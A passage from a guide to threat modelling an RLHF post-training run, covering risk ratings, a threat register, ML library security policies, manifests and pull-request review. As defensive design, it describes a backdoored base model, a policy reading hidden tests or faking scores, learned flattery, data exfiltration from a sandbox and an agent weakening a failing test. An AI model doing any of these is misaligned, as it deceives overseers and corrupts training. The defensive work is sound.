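The order also depends on a guess. If the backdoor's likelihood is 3 instead of 2, its priority rises to 300. Nobody on the team could say with confidence which likelihood is right, because there are no good statistics on how often publishers release backdoored models.

Multiplying the ratings treats them as measurements, but they only rank the threats. A threat with a severity of 10 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one with a 5. A backdoor that sabotages customers' software might do a thousand times more damage than a flattering tone, but its severity rating can be at most ten times higher on this scale.

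Averaging has a similar problem. DREAD, an older scheme designed to accompany STRIDE, averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In Mauri and Damiani's solar example, spoofing in the training data scored 4.0, tampering with that data 4.4 and tampering with the model 5.2. All three were rated "medium risk", and tampering with the data ranked below tampering with the model despite having the higher damage rating. Mauri and Damiani warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective. *Threat Modeling*, a course page from Portland State University, notes that DREAD has fallen out of favour at Microsoft.

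The severity of a threat depends on the system, so copying scores from a catalogue doesn't solve the problem. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to applications built on language models, rates the risk of attackers wasting a model's tokens higher when they need no special privileges than when they need high ones. In the planned run, "someone replaces a checkpoint" should be rated differently if only one job's account can write to the store than if every engineer can.

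A small team does better to sort threats by severity and use likelihood to order those of equal severity. The team can then use difficulty of detection to help choose the response. If nobody could detect a threat in time, monitoring won't help, and the team has to prevent it, limit the damage or knowingly accept the risk. Sorting by severity puts some very unlikely threats at the top, but the rule only requires a named person to make a written decision about each of them, which can be to do nothing.

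### A register of six threats

The table below is part of the planned run's threat register, in order of severity. The ratings and limits are illustrative.

| Threat (severity × likelihood × detection) | Response | Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The base model contains a backdoor from its supplier's training (10 × 2 × 10 = 200) | Accept | The product never lets the model run commands without a person's approval | Head of product | The release script refuses a model without a signed acceptance, or with unapproved commands switched on |
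| 2. The vendor's file puts a trigger into prompts (9 × 2 × 9 = 162) | Remove | Import takes only a comparison number, a choice and an annotator identifier | Data engineer | Import rejects a file that also contains prompts |
| 3. Annotators steer the model on one subject (8 × 4 × 7 = 224) | Reduce | No annotator supplies more than 5% of the labels on any subject | Labelling manager | Given 600 made-up comparisons on one subject, the assignment program gives nobody more than 30 |
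| 4. The policy's programs read hidden tests or change results (7 × 9 × 5 = 315) | Remove | Expected answers and scores stay on a machine that the sandbox can't reach | Infrastructure engineer | A program that searches for answers and tries to write a passing score finds nothing and scores 0 |
| 5. Users' choices teach the model to flatter (6 × 7 × 6 = 252) | Reduce | Import holds back any subject on which users and annotators differ by more than ten percentage points | Machine-learning researcher | Import holds back made-up data in which 70% of annotators but 40% of users prefer the frank answer |
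| 6. The vendor delivers careless labels (5 × 7 × 3 = 105) | Transfer | The vendor relabels, at its own cost, any batch that matches less than 85% of the gold comparisons | Purchasing manager | The acceptance check rejects a batch of random labels, and the draft contract contains the clause |

Sorting by the product would have ranked the hidden tests first, the flattery second, and the two most severe threats fourth and fifth.

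The team accepts the backdoor threat because it can't reliably find a backdoor or remove one. The requirement limits what a backdoor could do and gives the head of product a clear reason to reconsider. If the company later wants the model to operate customers' computers, the team can no longer accept the threat.

The earlier arithmetic can be used to check the 5% limit on annotators. If honest annotators prefer a refusal 80% of the time, one dishonest annotator at the limit lowers the share of labels favouring refusal to 76%, and the gap in the reward model's scores from 1.39 to 1.15. Reversing the order of the scores would take eight dishonest annotators on the same subject, but if there were no limit, one could do it. The limit also means the company needs at least 20 annotators for each subject, which will be difficult for subjects that need rare expertise.

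"Remove" applies only to the threat as worded in the register. Triggers in prompts that product users write need a separate entry, and so do programs that store answers to familiar test inputs.

Transferring a threat makes another party pay for it, but some of the harm may remain. Even if a labelling vendor pays to replace the careless labels that the company catches, the ones the company misses still make the model worse for its users.

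Engineers can write all six tests before the pipeline exists, using made-up data and a description of what each component should accept and return. The tests will fail at first because there is nothing to test, and each owner's job is to make them pass. Writing them early also exposes vague requirements, such as "the labels must be trustworthy", which doesn't define what counts as a pass. Nobody can write a test that finds an unknown backdoor trigger, so the backdoor test checks that the company made and recorded its decision.

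### Whether early analysis saves money

Security guides often argue that early threat modelling saves more than it costs. The Portland State page claims that a design flaw costs far less to fix during planning than in production, but gives no data. Other writers make the stronger claim that late fixes cost many times more.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) used data from 171 software projects to test the general claim that problems take more effort to fix later. They found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing it soon after it arose. A company therefore shouldn't justify its threat model with a standard multiplier for late fixes. But the study measured only the effort of resolving issues in ordinary software projects, and a late correction in RLHF can also mean that people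 have to produce data again and the company has to retrain the model.

Whether early analysis is worthwhile therefore depends on which decisions are hard to reverse. Three stand out in the planned run.

| Decision | Why it is hard to change later |
|---|---|
| What the labelling contract requires | If the vendor never recorded who made each label, nobody can add that information afterwards. At three minutes each, relabelling 50,000 comparisons would take 2,500 hours |
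| Where graders run | Engineers can move a grader, but the policy has already learned from its scores. The company has to return to a checkpoint from before the cheating, if it can identify one |
| How the network is laid out | Jobs, logs and credentials come to rely on connections that a safer layout would cut |

OpenAI's experience after the July 2026 incident is consistent with the last two rows.

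Many other decisions can wait, because the company can change β, the 5% limit, the approved package versions or the alert threshold by editing a setting any time before the run starts. Deciding them too early may waste time, since nobody knows how much users and annotators disagree until the first comparisons arrive.

Threat modelling can also start too soon. Scandariato and colleagues argue that analysts should look for threats once an initial architecture exists, because the threats depend on how the designers divide the system and what they assume about each part. A team with only a goal, such as "make the model better at coding", has no data stores or flows to examine. For the planned run, the best time is after the first data-flow diagram is drawn and before anyone signs the labelling contract. The analysis should start with the contract, the graders and the network.

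## Keeping the threat model in the code repository

Many software teams keep their threat model in the same repository as their code, though the invented company could use a shared document instead. A repository stores every version of every file and records who made each change. An engineer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main copy.

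Keeping the threat model in the code repository gives it the same history and review as the pipeline it describes. An engineer who adds an outside logging service can change the code and the diagram in one pull request, and a reviewer who sees only the code change can ask for the updated diagram. When the company releases a model, it labels the current state of the repository, including the threat model, with a version number. If release 1.3 misbehaves six months later, the team can look up the assumptions it made when training that release.

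*Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) lists several open-source projects with threat models on GitHub, including Kata Containers and HashiCorp's Vault Secrets Operator. PyTorch, the library that much of today's training code is built on, also keeps its security policy on GitHub. The pull request *Document CI/CD security philosophy* added about two dozen lines to that policy, and its record shows which two people approved the change.

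One drawback is that some of the people responsible for threats don't work in the repository. In the planned run's register, the head of product, the labelling manager and the purchasing manager own three of the six entries, so someone has to show them how to propose a change or do it for them. Another drawback is that an employee who can merge changes could weaken a control and edit the threat model to match. PyTorch's *Security Policy* describes a defence against this, in which a program merges each change only after checking its reviews against the rules for the files it touches. The company could require the threat model owner's approval for any change to the file or to the tests it names.

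### What the file contains

*A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* states that "there is no agreed standard for a 'threat model'", so the company can choose its own layout. This one would work for the planned run.

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Header | The owner, the date of the last review and the release it describes |
| Scope | The post-training run, from the vendor's upload to the released weights, but not the product's own servers |
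| Diagram | The 14 data flows and their trust boundaries |
| Assumptions | Each guess, what changes if it is wrong, and who will settle it |
| Assets | What needs protecting, and which property matters most |
| Adversaries | Those in scope with their access, and those out of scope with the reason |
| Threat register | Each threat's rating, response, requirement, owner and test |
| Accepted risks | Who accepted each one, when, and what would reopen the decision |
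| Outside artefacts | Versions and hashes of data, weights and settings stored elsewhere |

The team should write the diagram as text, either as a table of flows or in a language that a program turns into a drawing. If the team stores only a picture, a reviewer has to compare the old and new versions by eye to find a missing arrow.

Here is part of the file, with one threat.

```markdown
# Threat model: assistant post-training run
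Owner: security lead
Last review: 11 January 2027
Describes: release 1.3

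## Assumptions
A4. The vendor follows the assignments our program produces.
    If wrong: the limit in R3 does not hold.
    To settle: labelling manager

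## Threats
### T3. Annotators steer the model on one subject
- Rating: severity 8, likelihood 4, difficulty of detection 7
- Response: reduce
- Requirement R3: no annotator supplies more than 5% of the
  labels on any subject
- Test: tests/test_assignment.py, test_R3_annotator_limit
- Owner: labelling manager
- Residual risk: one person may hold several vendor accounts.
  Accepted by R. Lind, head of product, 11 January 2027
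```

The named test could look like this.

```python
def test_R3_annotator_limit():
    comparisons = make_comparisons(subject="medication", number=600)
    assignment = assign(comparisons, make_annotators(200))
    labels_each = Counter(assignment.values())
    assert len(assignment) == 600
    assert max(labels_each.values()) <= 30
```

The last line applies the register's limit of 30 labels per annotator. The line before it stops a program from passing by leaving most comparisons unassigned.

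The test depends on assumption A4. If the vendor hands the work to different people after receiving the assignments, the test will still pass, so the import process should also count each annotator's labels in the real delivery.

Some details should stay out of the file, since deleting a line later doesn't remove it from the repository's history. The file can say that gold comparisons, a decoy key and planted impossible tasks exist, but it shouldn't list them. The company should also check what goes into the sandbox's container image. Engineers often copy a whole repository into an image, and the policy's programs could then read a description of every trap the team had set.

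### Plain text or a structured format

The fragment uses Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Anyone can edit it without special software, and if all the entries follow one pattern, a script can check much of their content. For example, it could run on every pull request and reject any threat that has no owner or refers to a test that doesn't exist.

The script could not easily check whether the register covers the whole diagram. Structured formats make this easier by storing the diagram as data. With pytm, a team describes its system in a Python program, while Threagile uses a description in YAML, a text format for structured data. Both tools apply built-in rules to suggest threats. OWASP Threat Dragon lets people draw the diagram on screen and attach threats to its elements. Two narrower formats are Open Threat Model, for moving threat models between tools,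 and CycloneDX, for listing a product's components.

With the diagram stored as data, a program could list every flow that has no threat attached. It should check all 14 flows in the planned run, including the two that don't cross a trust boundary, because a threat doesn't have to cross one.

The company would have to keep the structured description up to date and teach machine-learning researchers to edit it. Built-in rules also reflect the systems their writers had in mind, so a rule written for web applications won't cover how a vendor assigns subjects to annotators. If a tool's developers abandon it, the company has to maintain the tool itself or convert its files, so it should check the date of the latest release before choosing a tool.

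Kohnfelder and Shostack accept that a standard format would make threat models easier for people and programs to review. But they wouldn't wait for one, because conversion takes work and early standardisation could lose useful variety. For a single run, Markdown with one structured table of flows is probably enough. A company with ten pipelines that share components would gain more from a full structured format.

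### What machine-learning libraries say they trust

The planned run will inherit assumptions from the libraries it uses, and some of those libraries publish them.

The policy shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 treats running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. A model is untrusted if an unknown developer made it or if its data came from unknown sources. PyTorch's distributed computing features are intended only for internal networks. They don't encrypt messages or check who is connecting, and they run whatever work they receive, so anyone on the network can run code with the permissions of the person who started the job.

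*Using TensorFlow Securely* (copy from June 2026) takes the same position on models for TensorFlow, an older library from Google. It also lists the input formats that TensorFlow's developers consider safe for untrusted data, including PNG images and CSV tables, and advises users to process untrusted data in any other format inside a sandbox.

These statements also determine what counts as a vulnerability. TensorFlow's developers accept a report only if the problem occurs in a scenario they call safe, and they ask the reporter to show how it violates the stated assumptions. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* describes a reported PyTorch flaw that several parties dispute because the behaviour is intentional, and it links to the policy's passage on distributed features. The company might regard that behaviour as a serious flaw, but it can't expect a fix, so it has to protect itself by isolating the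 network.

vLLM is one of the fast text generators that can produce the policy's answers during training. vLLM's *Security Policy* has a heading called "Threat model", under which it refers readers to a longer guide and to PyTorch's policy. vLLM publishes the guide with its documentation for each release, including 0.26.0. The table takes four assumptions from vLLM's security guide as it stood in September 2026.

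| vLLM's position | What it means for the planned run |
|---|---|
| Traffic between machines is insecure by default | The company has to put the machines on an isolated network, and ask the cluster provider who else can reach it |
| The server's API key doesn't protect the function that updates model weights during RLHF | Anyone who can reach the server could replace the policy's weights during the run |
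| Cache folders are private, and vLLM loads their contents without checking for tampering | Someone who can write to a cache folder may be able to run code |
| Everyone who can run code in a Ray cluster is equally trusted | Jobs that need separate credentials also need separate clusters |

Ray is software that distributes a job across many machines. When vLLM uses a particular Ray component to run on several machines, it copies nearly all the main process's environment variables to the other machines unless someone excludes them by name. These variables often include access keys, so a team could give each job its own key and still lose that separation because of this default.

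RLHF libraries have published less. A public catalogue's record of Hugging Face's *TRL* from around August 2025 lists a readme, contribution guide, licence, code of conduct and citation file, but no security file. TRL builds on Transformers, another Hugging Face library, which does have one. A January 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *Security Policy* warns that downloading other people's files carries risks.

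verl, a widely used library for reinforcement learning on language models, seems to be in a similar position. Snyk's *verl*, a security company's page about the package from December 2025, lists the security policy as missing. A copy of verl's repository from 1 April 2026 shows no security file at the top level, although there could have been one in a subfolder. verl works with vLLM, so a company that uses the two together takes on vLLM's assumptions even if verl doesn't repeat them.

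When a library has no policy, users have to work out which inputs they can trust, though the library isn't necessarily unsafe. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-50461* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a verl script that loaded model files in a mode that lets a malicious file run code. PyTorch's policy is never to use that mode for untrusted checkpoints, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-50461* (2025) cites the policy as a reference. INCIBE's entry gives the affected version as 3.0.0, but Snyk's *verl@0.9.0* lists 0.9.0 as the latest release a year later. A script that checked for the flaw using the entry's version number could therefore have missed it.

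Snyk's later page also lists a flaw in a verl function called math_equal, which could run text as code. Judging by its name, the function probably compares mathematical answers, as a grader would. If so, text written by the policy could run on the grading machine, outside the sandbox, and the team would need to add that path to its diagram.

Published assumptions can also be wrong. PyTorch's restricted loading mode, weights_only=True, is meant to read weights without running any code in the file. GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reports that PyTorch's documentation described the mode as safe, but that a malicious file could still run commands. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), the flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The policy released with 2.6.0 called the mode secure "to our knowledge", but GitHub's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) later reported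 another flaw in it.

If the company's file contained only "restricted loading is safe", nobody would know when to revisit the claim. If it contained "restricted loading is safe in PyTorch 2.6.0, checked in March 2025", someone would at least have a reason to check again after an upgrade or a new warning.

Recorded settings also need to be tested, because the software may not apply them. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a flaw in vLLM 0.14.1 that allowed code from a downloaded model to run even when the user had disabled it. Two files, each for a particular model family, hard-coded the opposite setting. A test that read the company's configuration would have passed. A better test loads a harmless model whose code tries to create a file, then checks that the file doesn't exist. It should use the same model family as the real run, because this flaw affected only two families.

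These security files are useful sources of assumptions, but they don't replace the company's own threat model. They describe what a library's users have to protect, and don't list an owner or test for each threat. They also contain little about false labels. PyTorch's policy mentions poisoned data mainly in a footnote that links to two papers.

### Linking what lies outside the repository

A training run depends on more than its code. The comparisons and weights are usually too large for a code repository, the comparisons include private conversations, and the purchasing department probably holds the vendor's contract. The repository can instead hold a manifest, a short file that identifies each artefact stored elsewhere by its version and, where possible, its hash.

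| Outside artefact | What the manifest records | What a match leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Hash, number of records and delivery date | Whether the labels are honest |
| Starting weights | Publisher's version and a hash for each file | What the publisher trained the model on |
| Coding tasks | Version, hash and who reviewed them | Faulty tests that the reviewer missed |
| Annotator instructions | Hash, and which batches used them | Whether annotators followed them |
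| Vendor contract | Date, hash of the signed copy and relevant clauses | Whether the vendor complies |
| Container image | Hash | Flaws in the approved software |
| Cluster settings | Hash of an exported copy | Changes after the export, and the provider's own settings |

The manifest should identify a container image by its hash because a name such as "training-latest" may later point to a different image. PyTorch prevents this for its own pre-built images by using labels that can't be reassigned. The manifest can also record the file format of the weights, so that the download process can reject any other format. PyTorch's policy rates safetensors as the safest format, and Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises developers to choose a safe format early or convert the model before sharing it.

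The training job should check the manifest when it starts and stop if anything differs. On a pull request, the company needs to check only that the manifest is complete. Running the training job's check there would be dangerous because the test machine would need a key to the comparison store. According to PyTorch's policy, some of the project's test machines run code from unrelated pull requests one after another, so a malicious change could leave something behind to attack the next one. PyTorch therefore doesn't rely on its repository's storage for secrets.

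Cluster settings are harder to link because they can change while a run is in progress. A hash taken on Monday does not reflect a firewall rule that someone opened on Tuesday. The company could export the settings every hour and alert someone to any difference, but it would still miss changes to settings that only the provider can see.

Comparisons can also change for good reasons. If the company deletes a product user's conversations at their request, the dataset's hash changes. The manifest should then keep the old hash, the new one and the reason for the change. After the deletion, nobody can check the old data against the old hash, so people have to take the record for an earlier release on trust.

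A hash for each record would help the team find what had changed, but it can reveal which annotator the record came from. The company has only 200 annotators, so someone who knows their identifiers can hash all 200 and see which one matches. A hash of the whole comparison file doesn't have this weakness, because nobody could guess 60,000 records at once. If the team needs a hash for each record, it should include a secret key in the calculation.

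The manifest also can't record events at the vendor. Suppose the vendor updates its labelling tool and the new version always shows the older model's answer on the left. Annotators who tend to pick the left-hand answer would now favour the older model, and the delivered file would look normal. The contract could require the vendor to name the tool's version in each delivery, so the team can at least see when a change in labels coincided with an update.

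### What official guidance asks for

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) sets out the minimum software testing recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. Threat modelling is the first of the eleven techniques it lists. The guidelines recommend modelling threats early, repeating the exercise during development, and using the results to decide what to test most thoroughly.

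They don't prescribe a document format, but they say that testers need references to check software against, such as a specification or a security policy, and a requirement that exists only in someone's head can't serve as one. They also suggest that threat modelling can identify small, risky pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, for a person to read. In the planned run, the code that passes the annotator's preferences to the trainer would be a good candidate, because one swapped variable could reverse every label.

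The NIST document is limited as a guide for RLHF because it omits the specialised testing that machine-learning code needs. It also omits configuration files, where a team would normally set the penalty coefficient β, so a company could meet the document's minimum and still train with the wrong penalty.

European law goes further on written records. Kohnfelder and Shostack explain that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many technology products to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation from late 2027. Their view that this amounts to requiring public threat models seems too strong, because a company can put an assessment in its technical documentation without publishing it. Another provision they quote comes closer, since it requires products to come with information about foreseeable circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity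 risks. Whether the Act would cover the invented company depends on what it sells and where.

Buyers can ask for threat models too. Kohnfelder and Shostack cite Australian guidance that calls for a "full and detailed threat model" and is written for buyers of industrial control systems.

### Publishing the document or keeping it private

Kohnfelder and Shostack argue for publishing threat models mainly because "secure" means different things to different customers. A published threat model shows which threats the designers considered, so customers can check it against their own concerns and protect themselves against any that it leaves out. Outsiders may also point out a threat that the designers missed.

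The document might help attackers, but Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that if a design-level description does so, it has probably exposed a real weakness that the company should fix. They say they have faced this dilemma only when threat modelling a product that had shipped and had to stay compatible with older versions.

Their evidence comes mostly from experience. They cite Apple and Google's COVID-19 exposure notification system, where many objections concerned imagined designs and a public document could address them. But they did no formal survey and didn't measure whether publication reduced attacks or helped customers. Mavaddat argues in a critical reply, *Should We Publish Threat Models?*, that they first need to clarify what a threat model is. This request is reasonable because their definition is broad enough to include security guides and the rules of a bug bounty programme. A customer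 who asks for a threat model could receive documents with very different levels of detail.

RLHF also has controls that work less well once an attacker knows their thresholds. In the planned run, import holds back a subject if users' and annotators' preferences differ by more than ten percentage points. Suppose both groups prefer the frank answer 70% of the time, and users have submitted 400 choices on the subject. An attacker who knows the limit can add 59 false choices, which lowers the users' figure to 61% and keeps the gap at nine points. Without knowing the limit, the attacker would have to guess how many to add and might set off the check.

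The company can publish the fact that such a limit exists and keep its value private. Kohnfelder and Shostack give the similar example of banknotes, which include secret details that help printers recognise forgeries. The public knows that these details exist but not what they are. The same approach works for gold comparisons, hidden tests and decoy keys. If one of these secrets leaks, the company can replace it without redesigning the pipeline.

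Kohnfelder and Shostack recommend removing personal names, trade secrets and links to internal systems from a threat model before publishing it, then adding any context that outsiders need. They advise keeping threats the company has already dealt with, because readers may otherwise assume that nobody thought of them. They also want the mitigations included, so that customers can assess them instead of being told "trust us".

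A company can also share the document under a confidentiality agreement. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this better than nothing, but it prevents wide public review and makes it harder for potential customers to compare products. Such an agreement may still suit the most detailed version of the file for the planned run, which describes how the vendor's staff could cheat.

For the planned run, the company could keep a public file with the scope, threats, mitigations and exclusions, and a private one with limits, names and unfinished work. It then wouldn't have to redact the document for every release. The public file should include the accepted risk that the base model contains a backdoor, because the company's requirement that a person approve every command protects only its own product. Customers who connect the model to another system need to know about the risk so they can add the same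 protection there.

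## Reviewing the threat model when the pipeline changes

The company should hold its first review after it has a data-flow diagram and a threat register, but before anyone merges pipeline code or signs the labelling contract. Everyone who owns a threat in the register attends, along with the security lead, who owns the document. One engineer from outside the project also attends, because an outsider is more likely to question what the team takes for granted.

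The owners need to attend because security work often stalls when responsibility is unclear. In *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps*, Rajapakse, Zahedi and Babar (2022) analysed 48 webinars, talks and panel discussions by practitioners and found that unclear roles, goals and ownership made it harder for developers, security staff and operations staff to test software together.

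### The first review

Reviewers can trace one comparison from an annotator's screen to the released weights, then one coding task from its source to the policy's reward. At each step, they ask which assumptions about its input the step relies on and how anyone would know if one were wrong.

Suppose the threat model relies on each comparison having an annotator identifier. The purchasing manager might mention that the draft contract lets the vendor reuse an identifier when someone leaves. One identifier could then cover several people, and the team couldn't tell which of them made a given comparison. If the team finds this before the contract is signed, it can fix the problem with one sentence in the contract.

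The review should block approval if:

- a data flow or threat has no owner;
- a requirement is too vague for anyone to write a test for it;
- nobody has signed for a risk that the team proposes to accept;
- an unsettled assumption affects the contract, the graders or the network, which are hard to change later.

Disagreement over whether a likelihood is 3 or 4 shouldn't block approval, and neither should an undecided value of β or a test with no code to run on yet. Approval at this stage only allows engineers to start building. They can't merge a component until its tests pass.

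### What reopens the document

Most later changes affect only part of the threat model, so the team doesn't have to reread all of it each time.

| Change | Parts to reread | First question | Would a pull request show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data source or vendor | Diagram, adversaries, threats to the comparisons | Who can now add or alter records, and how many? | Usually, in the import code or the manifest |
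| Changed reward or grader | Assets, threats from the policy, flattery | What could now score well without being good? | Yes |
| New tool or network access for the policy | Assumptions, diagram, every threat ruled out for lack of a connection | What can the policy's programs now reach? | Yes, unless someone changes the cluster directly |
| New base model | Outside artefacts, adversaries, accepted risks | Does the signed acceptance of the backdoor risk cover this supplier? | Yes, in the manifest |
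| More capable policy | Likelihood ratings, sandbox, accepted risks | Which threats did we call unlikely because the model was weak? | Often not |
| Incident elsewhere | Threats to the same component, credentials, exclusions | Would the same thing have worked here? | No |

A policy can become more capable during a run without anyone changing the code. The team therefore needs to choose a measurable trigger for reviewing the threat model in advance, such as a score on a set of sandbox-escape exercises, and test saved checkpoints against it.

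Each team needs to make someone responsible for checking, by a set deadline, whether an incident elsewhere affects its pipeline. When malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in March 2026, any team that used the library had to find out that day whether it had installed one and what an attacker could access with the stolen keys.

### Owners, protected branches and automatic checks

Repository settings can enforce much of this. A protected branch is one that people can change only through a pull request with the required approvals and passing checks. The company protects its main branch, which holds the approved code and threat model. It also keeps an owners file, which maps folders to the people who must approve changes to them:

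```text
/threat-model.md    @security-lead
/sandbox/           @infrastructure-engineer
/graders/           @ml-researcher
/import/            @data-engineer
/.github/           @security-lead
```

The last line covers the settings for the checks. Without it, an engineer could switch off a check in the same pull request that would have failed that check. If a line names two owners, GitHub's basic owner rule accepts approval from either, so the company needs another rule wherever it wants approval from both.

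A template adds questions to the description of each new pull request:

1. Does data or code cross a trust boundary in a new place?
2. Can the policy's programs read, change or reach anything new?
3. Does this change what earns a reward?
4. Which threats and assumptions did you reread?

The script that rejects threats without an owner or a test can now also require every test to pass, except tests for components that don't exist yet. It should compare the proposal with the main branch and require the security lead's approval if the pull request removes a threat, lowers a rating or edits a named test. If an engineer answers "no" to the second question but has changed the sandbox folder, the script can block the merge until someone explains the mismatch.

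The checks should run the main branch's copy of each test as well as the proposed copy. Otherwise an engineer or a coding agent could make a failing test pass by weakening it.

### A pull request that adds web search

Suppose the policy keeps failing coding tasks because it learned an old version of a package. An engineer opens a pull request to let the policy search the web from its sandbox. The pull request adds a search tool, a key for the search service, and a network rule that allows the sandbox to open the pages the search returns.

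She answers "yes" to the first two questions and adds two flows to the diagram. Queries and page requests now leave the sandbox for the internet, and results and pages come back. The assumption that the sandbox has no network access is now false, so she restores the threats that the team had ruled out based on it.

| New threat | How live search makes it possible |
|---|---|
| W1. The policy copies published solutions | If the 2,000 tasks came from a public dataset, their answers may be online |
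| W2. The policy's programs send data out | A query can contain any text the program can read |
| W3. An outsider influences what the policy learns | The policy may copy code or follow instructions from a web page and earn a reward for the result |
| W4. The policy gets help from another service | An allowed page may lead to a chatbot, like the one an OpenAI agent reached in September 2026 |
| W5. The policy's programs misuse the search key | The key is inside the sandbox |

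W1 would directly affect training. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a hard task, solves it honestly once and finds the answer online once. Both programs score 1, so the average is 2/16 and each has an advantage of 0.875. Training would strengthen looking up the answer as much as working it out.

The owners file requires the infrastructure engineer to approve the sandbox and the security lead to approve the threat model. The machine-learning researcher also has to approve, because under W1 a passing score no longer shows that the policy solved the task. The head of product would need to approve only if someone proposed accepting one of the new risks.

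The engineer has edited the test that checks that the sandbox can't open connections, to allow connections to the search service. Her version of the test passes but the main branch's version fails, so the reviewers have to decide openly whether to drop the requirement.

The reviewers consider allowing only the search service and blocking every other address. That would make W4 less likely, but the service would still receive whatever the policy's programs put in a query, and its results could still contain solutions. Nobody can write a test showing that queries will never carry hidden data. The reviewers reject the pull request, citing W1, W2 and the failed test.

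The engineer then proposes a different design, which puts a copy of the packages' documentation in the container image, along with a small search program that runs inside the sandbox. OpenAI's offline environments similarly use a stored copy of web material. The only new data flow now happens before training, when the company downloads the documentation.

This removes W2, W4 and W5, because the sandbox has no connection and no key. W1 and W3 are still possible, since the downloaded pages could include a solution or harmful code, but the team can now inspect a fixed set of pages. The second pull request needs three tests:

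- the original test still finds that the sandbox can't open a connection;
- searching the copy for distinctive lines from the tasks' known solutions finds nothing;
- the container image's hash matches the one in the manifest.

All three pass, and the reviewers approve the change and record W1 and W3 in the register as reduced risks. The policy won't learn to search the live web this way, so the company will have to reopen the decision if it later wants a model that can.

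### Changes that the checks miss

A vendor can change its staff without changing anything in the company's repository. Suppose it replaces 80 of the 200 annotators halfway through the work, and the new annotators take over their identifiers. The file format, the number of labels per identifier and every automatic check would stay the same.

Gold comparisons could reveal a general fall in quality. If 80 newcomers have each answered five, the company has 400 answers, enough to notice a drop in agreement from 90% to 80%. But five answers per person are far too few to tell who is responsible. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report staff changes and never reuse identifiers.

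The cluster operator can likewise appoint a new administrator or change its access rules. Before each training run, the security lead should ask both suppliers what has changed.

Automatic checks also can't show whether the register is complete. If it contains six threats and all six tests pass, the script reports full coverage, even if the team overlooked ten others. A test can pass because it is too weak, so reviewers need to read the tests as well as the results.

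### How people review security changes

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests written by AI coding agents in popular GitHub repositories and confirmed by hand that 1,293 concerned security. Among closed pull requests, people had merged 61.5% of those concerning security and 77.3% of the others. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security pull requests and 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the rest.

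Most of the difference in acceptance between security changes and other changes disappears among pull requests of similar size, which Siddiq and colleagues measured by the length of the description. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that reviewers treat security changes much more cautiously.

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
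| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three-quarters of the security changes had long descriptions, compared with 29% of the others. Among changes with long descriptions, security changes took a median of 16.5 hours to close and the others 5.7 hours, so long descriptions don't explain all of the extra caution.

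The mix of agents also affects the gap in merge rates between security and other pull requests. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of the other pull requests but only about a fifth of the security ones, and people merged its work unusually often and quickly. The overall gap was nearly 16 percentage points, but for four of the five agents it was under six.

In repositories that also appeared in the agent data, reviewers merged 79.2% of 634 security pull requests written by people, a higher rate than for those written by agents. Siddiq and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers are more wary of agents, but the comparison doesn't separate large changes from small ones.

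The data ends in the third quarter of 2025, so it covers older agents, and it shows what reviewers accepted, which may differ from what was safe. The speed of some decisions is still a concern for the planned run. Pull requests with short descriptions closed within minutes whether or not they concerned security. Security changes to configuration or compliance files closed in a median of 0.86 hours, compared with 9.95 hours for new security features. In an RLHF pipeline, a one-line change to a configuration file might open the sandbox to the internet, so the company should base its required approvals on which file changes, regardless of the size of the change.

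### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reviewer can block a dangerous change without noticing the danger. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request that let a user supply the identifier of a saved run. Existing code elsewhere didn't check that the run belonged to the user's project, so a user in one project could read another project's data. An automated reviewer blocked the change, but only because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the missing ownership check in place.

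Chen and colleagues built a benchmark that scores a reviewer's verdict separately from its diagnosis. For each dangerous pull request, they specified in advance the flaw the reviewer had to find and the evidence it had to give. They used 31 of these cases to compare CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own tool, PRGuard.

CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 pull requests but identified the intended flaw in only 16. PRGuard blocked 22 and identified the intended flaw in all 22. In 14 of the cases, the code lacked a check it needed. Each tool blocked nine of these, but PRGuard identified the flaw in all nine and CodeRabbit in only three. CodeRabbit also missed all seven flaws whose evidence was outside the changed files.

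PRGuard's lead is less convincing than these totals suggest, because a version of PRGuard had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. Each tool identified 12 of the remaining 19. CodeRabbit correctly blocked and explained 12, with the required evidence, and PRGuard did so for nine. PRGuard had also discovered six of the eight flaws that CodeRabbit blocked for the wrong reason. The study is good evidence that a tool can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, but it only weakly supports the claim that PRGuard is the better reviewer.

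The web-search pull request has the same difficulty as those seven flaws. Its changed lines show a search tool and a network rule, but the concern comes from an assumption in the threat model and the public source of the coding tasks. Reviewers should therefore cite the threat number and the evidence when they refuse a change, as the company's reviewers did. They can then check whether the author's new version deals with that threat.

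### Why text in a pull request is untrusted

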